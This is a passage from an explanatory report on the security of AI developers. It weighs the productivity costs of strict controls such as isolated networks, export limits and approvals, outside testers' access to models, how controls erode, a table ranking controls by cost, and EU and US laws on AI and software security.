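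ISL4 would interfere with much more of the working day. Engineers could not use AI coding assistants that run outside their local systems, and could work remotely only from approved locations. At ISL5, no one could work remotely on the most sensitive methods, and some staff might have to live on site. The restrictions would allow no exceptions, even during a serious breakdown.

The 20 participants in RAND's workshop disagreed strongly about measures like these. Those who wanted strict security and those who stressed its expense generally agreed that it was needed and would be expensive, but they differed over whether a particular company's secrets were valuable enough to justify the disruption. People from intelligence agencies mostly considered shielded buildings essential for defending against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

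Some supporters of the highest security level also warn about its drawbacks. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, said that dividing up information as strictly as secret US government programmes do would bring "prohibitive productivity costs". She added that government clearances take too long for the AI industry, that many technical staff are not US citizens, and that few engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre.

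Thiergart and colleagues tried to reduce these costs in the draft standard they published the next year. Research that needs no direct access to the weights could take place outside the enclaves, for example in an office in San Francisco connected to the isolated network. For training across several sites, the draft mentions the speculative possibility of exchanging updates once a day on physical disks.

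Slow data export also affects everyday research. In RAND's example, a server limited to 400 KB an hour would take half an hour to release a 200 KB chart, more than 12 hours for a 5 MB file of results, and more than ten days for 100 MB of adapter weights. This could work for a researcher who mostly needs summaries, but not for one who regularly moves trained adapters to other machines.

Waiting for approvals takes more time than reviewing the requests. Suppose 50 researchers each need two approvals a week, and each approval takes a colleague five minutes but arrives an hour after the request. The colleagues spend about eight hours a week on reviews, while the researchers wait a total of 100 hours. The researchers can do other work while they wait, but the company would still gain more from having someone available to answer quickly than from shortening the reviews.

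If security slows research, a developer may need more computing power to reach the same performance. According to the RAND report, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a developer that relied only on its own methods would need roughly 11% more computing power after a year if security slowed their improvement by 10%, and roughly 68% more if security halved the rate of improvement.

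These sums leave out people who resign and ideas that nobody has because two teams couldn't talk. Measuring the same work with and without the controls would give a better answer. The prototypes Anthropic built to test isolated networks could provide such a measurement, if the company publishes the results.

Preparing for stricter security can be much less disruptive than switching to it. *Things I’d suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post addressed to AI companies' heads of security, suggests doing the slow groundwork early and leaving the final switch for later. For instance, a company could install extra network cables before it needs them, or find out which websites its staff rely on before it blocks any.

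### Openness

Restrictions on a model also keep out people who would use it responsibly. Independent safety researchers may find problems that the developer missed, and defenders can use a capable model to find flaws before criminals do. Small companies need access to compete with large ones.

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some outside testers had only days, instead of weeks, to study a model before its release. The rush to release models explains much of this, and the tests are also becoming more expensive to run. Security can reduce testers' access further, as it did when Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models.

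Developers have good reasons to restrict access. The testers most likely to find dangerous abilities need models with reduced safeguards, and the 2026 incidents showed that a mistake in a test environment can harm organisations not involved in the test. Every additional account is another that someone can steal. If a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, limiting it to defenders for a few months gives them time to fix those flaws.

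Formal access rules can favour affiliation over skill. Anthropic's Red Team tier accepts only organisations, so even an experienced independent researcher can't join alone. Honest applicants may wait two weeks for a decision, while a criminal with a stolen key can start at once. A developer that chooses its own testers can also avoid its harshest critics, deliberately or not.

Research into a model's inner workings is even harder to arrange, because it often requires access to the weights. Outside researchers can study open models without permission, but their findings may not apply to the most capable closed models. The developer of a closed model could let them work on its own machines and limit what they take away. This would protect the weights, but it would also let the developer monitor its critics' research.

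How strict access controls should be depends on what outsiders would receive. Letting a few vetted researchers test an unreleased model adds little risk of theft, since they never hold the weights, and it can reveal problems while the developer can still fix them. Giving thousands of people a model that reliably writes working attacks is much riskier, so stricter checks are easier to justify.

Security requirements can also be harder on small developers. To meet RAND's minimum at SL3, a developer with 1,000 employees would need 50 security staff, but one with 40 employees would need 24, or 60% of its staff. A start-up with valuable weights might have to rent secure infrastructure from a larger company and trust that company's employees.

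### Erosion under pressure

A control can work well at first and then weaken as people look for ways to get their work done. LiteLLM relaxed its release approvals to publish bug fixes faster and suffered an attack later the same week. Claude Code users paid less attention to permission requests as the number grew.

People often work around a slow control instead of removing it. A researcher who waits a day for data may keep a private copy, and a team locked out during an outage may set up a simpler login and forget to delete it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists extra copies and weaker login methods among the ways attackers bypass a system's main protection. The original control still looks strong in an audit because nobody has changed it.

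Cooldowns lasted better in the projects that Tanaka and colleagues studied. Three projects of the package manager Homebrew removed theirs while investigating why updates had stopped arriving, but later put them back. Projects that changed their default waiting period always lengthened it.

The study lasted only ten months, and many projects had adopted a cooldown near the end, so it may have ended too early to show much erosion. A cooldown also requires very little effort once it is running, while an approval rule interrupts someone each time it applies and needs more maintenance. A company could remove approvals for harmless actions so that people take the remaining ones seriously. It could also make every exception expire automatically and occasionally submit a deliberately faulty change to see whether reviewers notice.

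### Which controls are worth paying for?

The cheapest controls protect against methods that almost any attacker can use. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged that even the weakest attackers could exploit exposed credentials, faulty settings, deceived employees and compromised software packages. These attacks succeed mainly because defenders make mistakes, and much of the work needed to fix them is routine. The table lists the main controls in rough order of cost.

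| Control | Main cost | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Lock files with hashes | Someone has to update them | Files the team has not approved |
| Three-day cooldown with a security exception | Slightly older software | Malicious releases that others find quickly |
| Narrow credentials that expire | Setup and occasional failed jobs | Use of old or overly powerful keys |
| Safetensors and restricted loaders | Some models won't load | Code hidden in model files |
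| Internal mirror of approved packages | Staff to run it and approve versions | Look-alike packages and unapproved releases |
| Two-party authorization | Waiting for approval | Harmful changes through one stolen account |
| Strict limits on outgoing data | Slow exports | Bulk theft of weights |
| Isolated networks, shielded buildings and vetted staff | Years of preparation, less collaboration and less remote work | Many operations by state intelligence services |

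The insurance company should adopt the first four controls whatever else it does. It should also require two people to approve each release of the e-mail sorter, since releases are infrequent and a bad one could affect every customer. An internal mirror becomes worthwhile if several teams share it. Strict output limits would protect weights that the company could recreate in a few days, so blocking the training job from contacting unfamiliar addresses would be more useful.

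A developer of highly capable models needs every control in the table down to the limits on outgoing data, because criminal groups have reason to steal its weights. The last row makes sense only if a state would mount a serious operation to steal the company's models or methods and the theft would do great harm.

### What the law already requires

EU law now makes some of these controls mandatory for some developers. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. Signatories must state which attackers, including insiders, their security should withstand. They must also let qualified outside evaluators test their models, with some exceptions.

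The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From December 2027 they must also check the outside components they use, keep a software bill of materials and provide security updates. Where technically possible, they must release those updates separately from new features. LiteLLM's April fix, which was released with other changes, would have been much easier to recognise in a separate security release.

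The Act doesn't apply to volunteers who publish free software outside any commercial activity. It requires companies to check the components they build into their products. The insurance company's e-mail sorter is an internal tool, so the Act should not cover it, but the company would still have to protect customers' personal data under privacy law.

In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering, including by their own staff. The law doesn't prescribe a security level, so developers can choose their own controls, but they can be fined for not following their published framework. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027.
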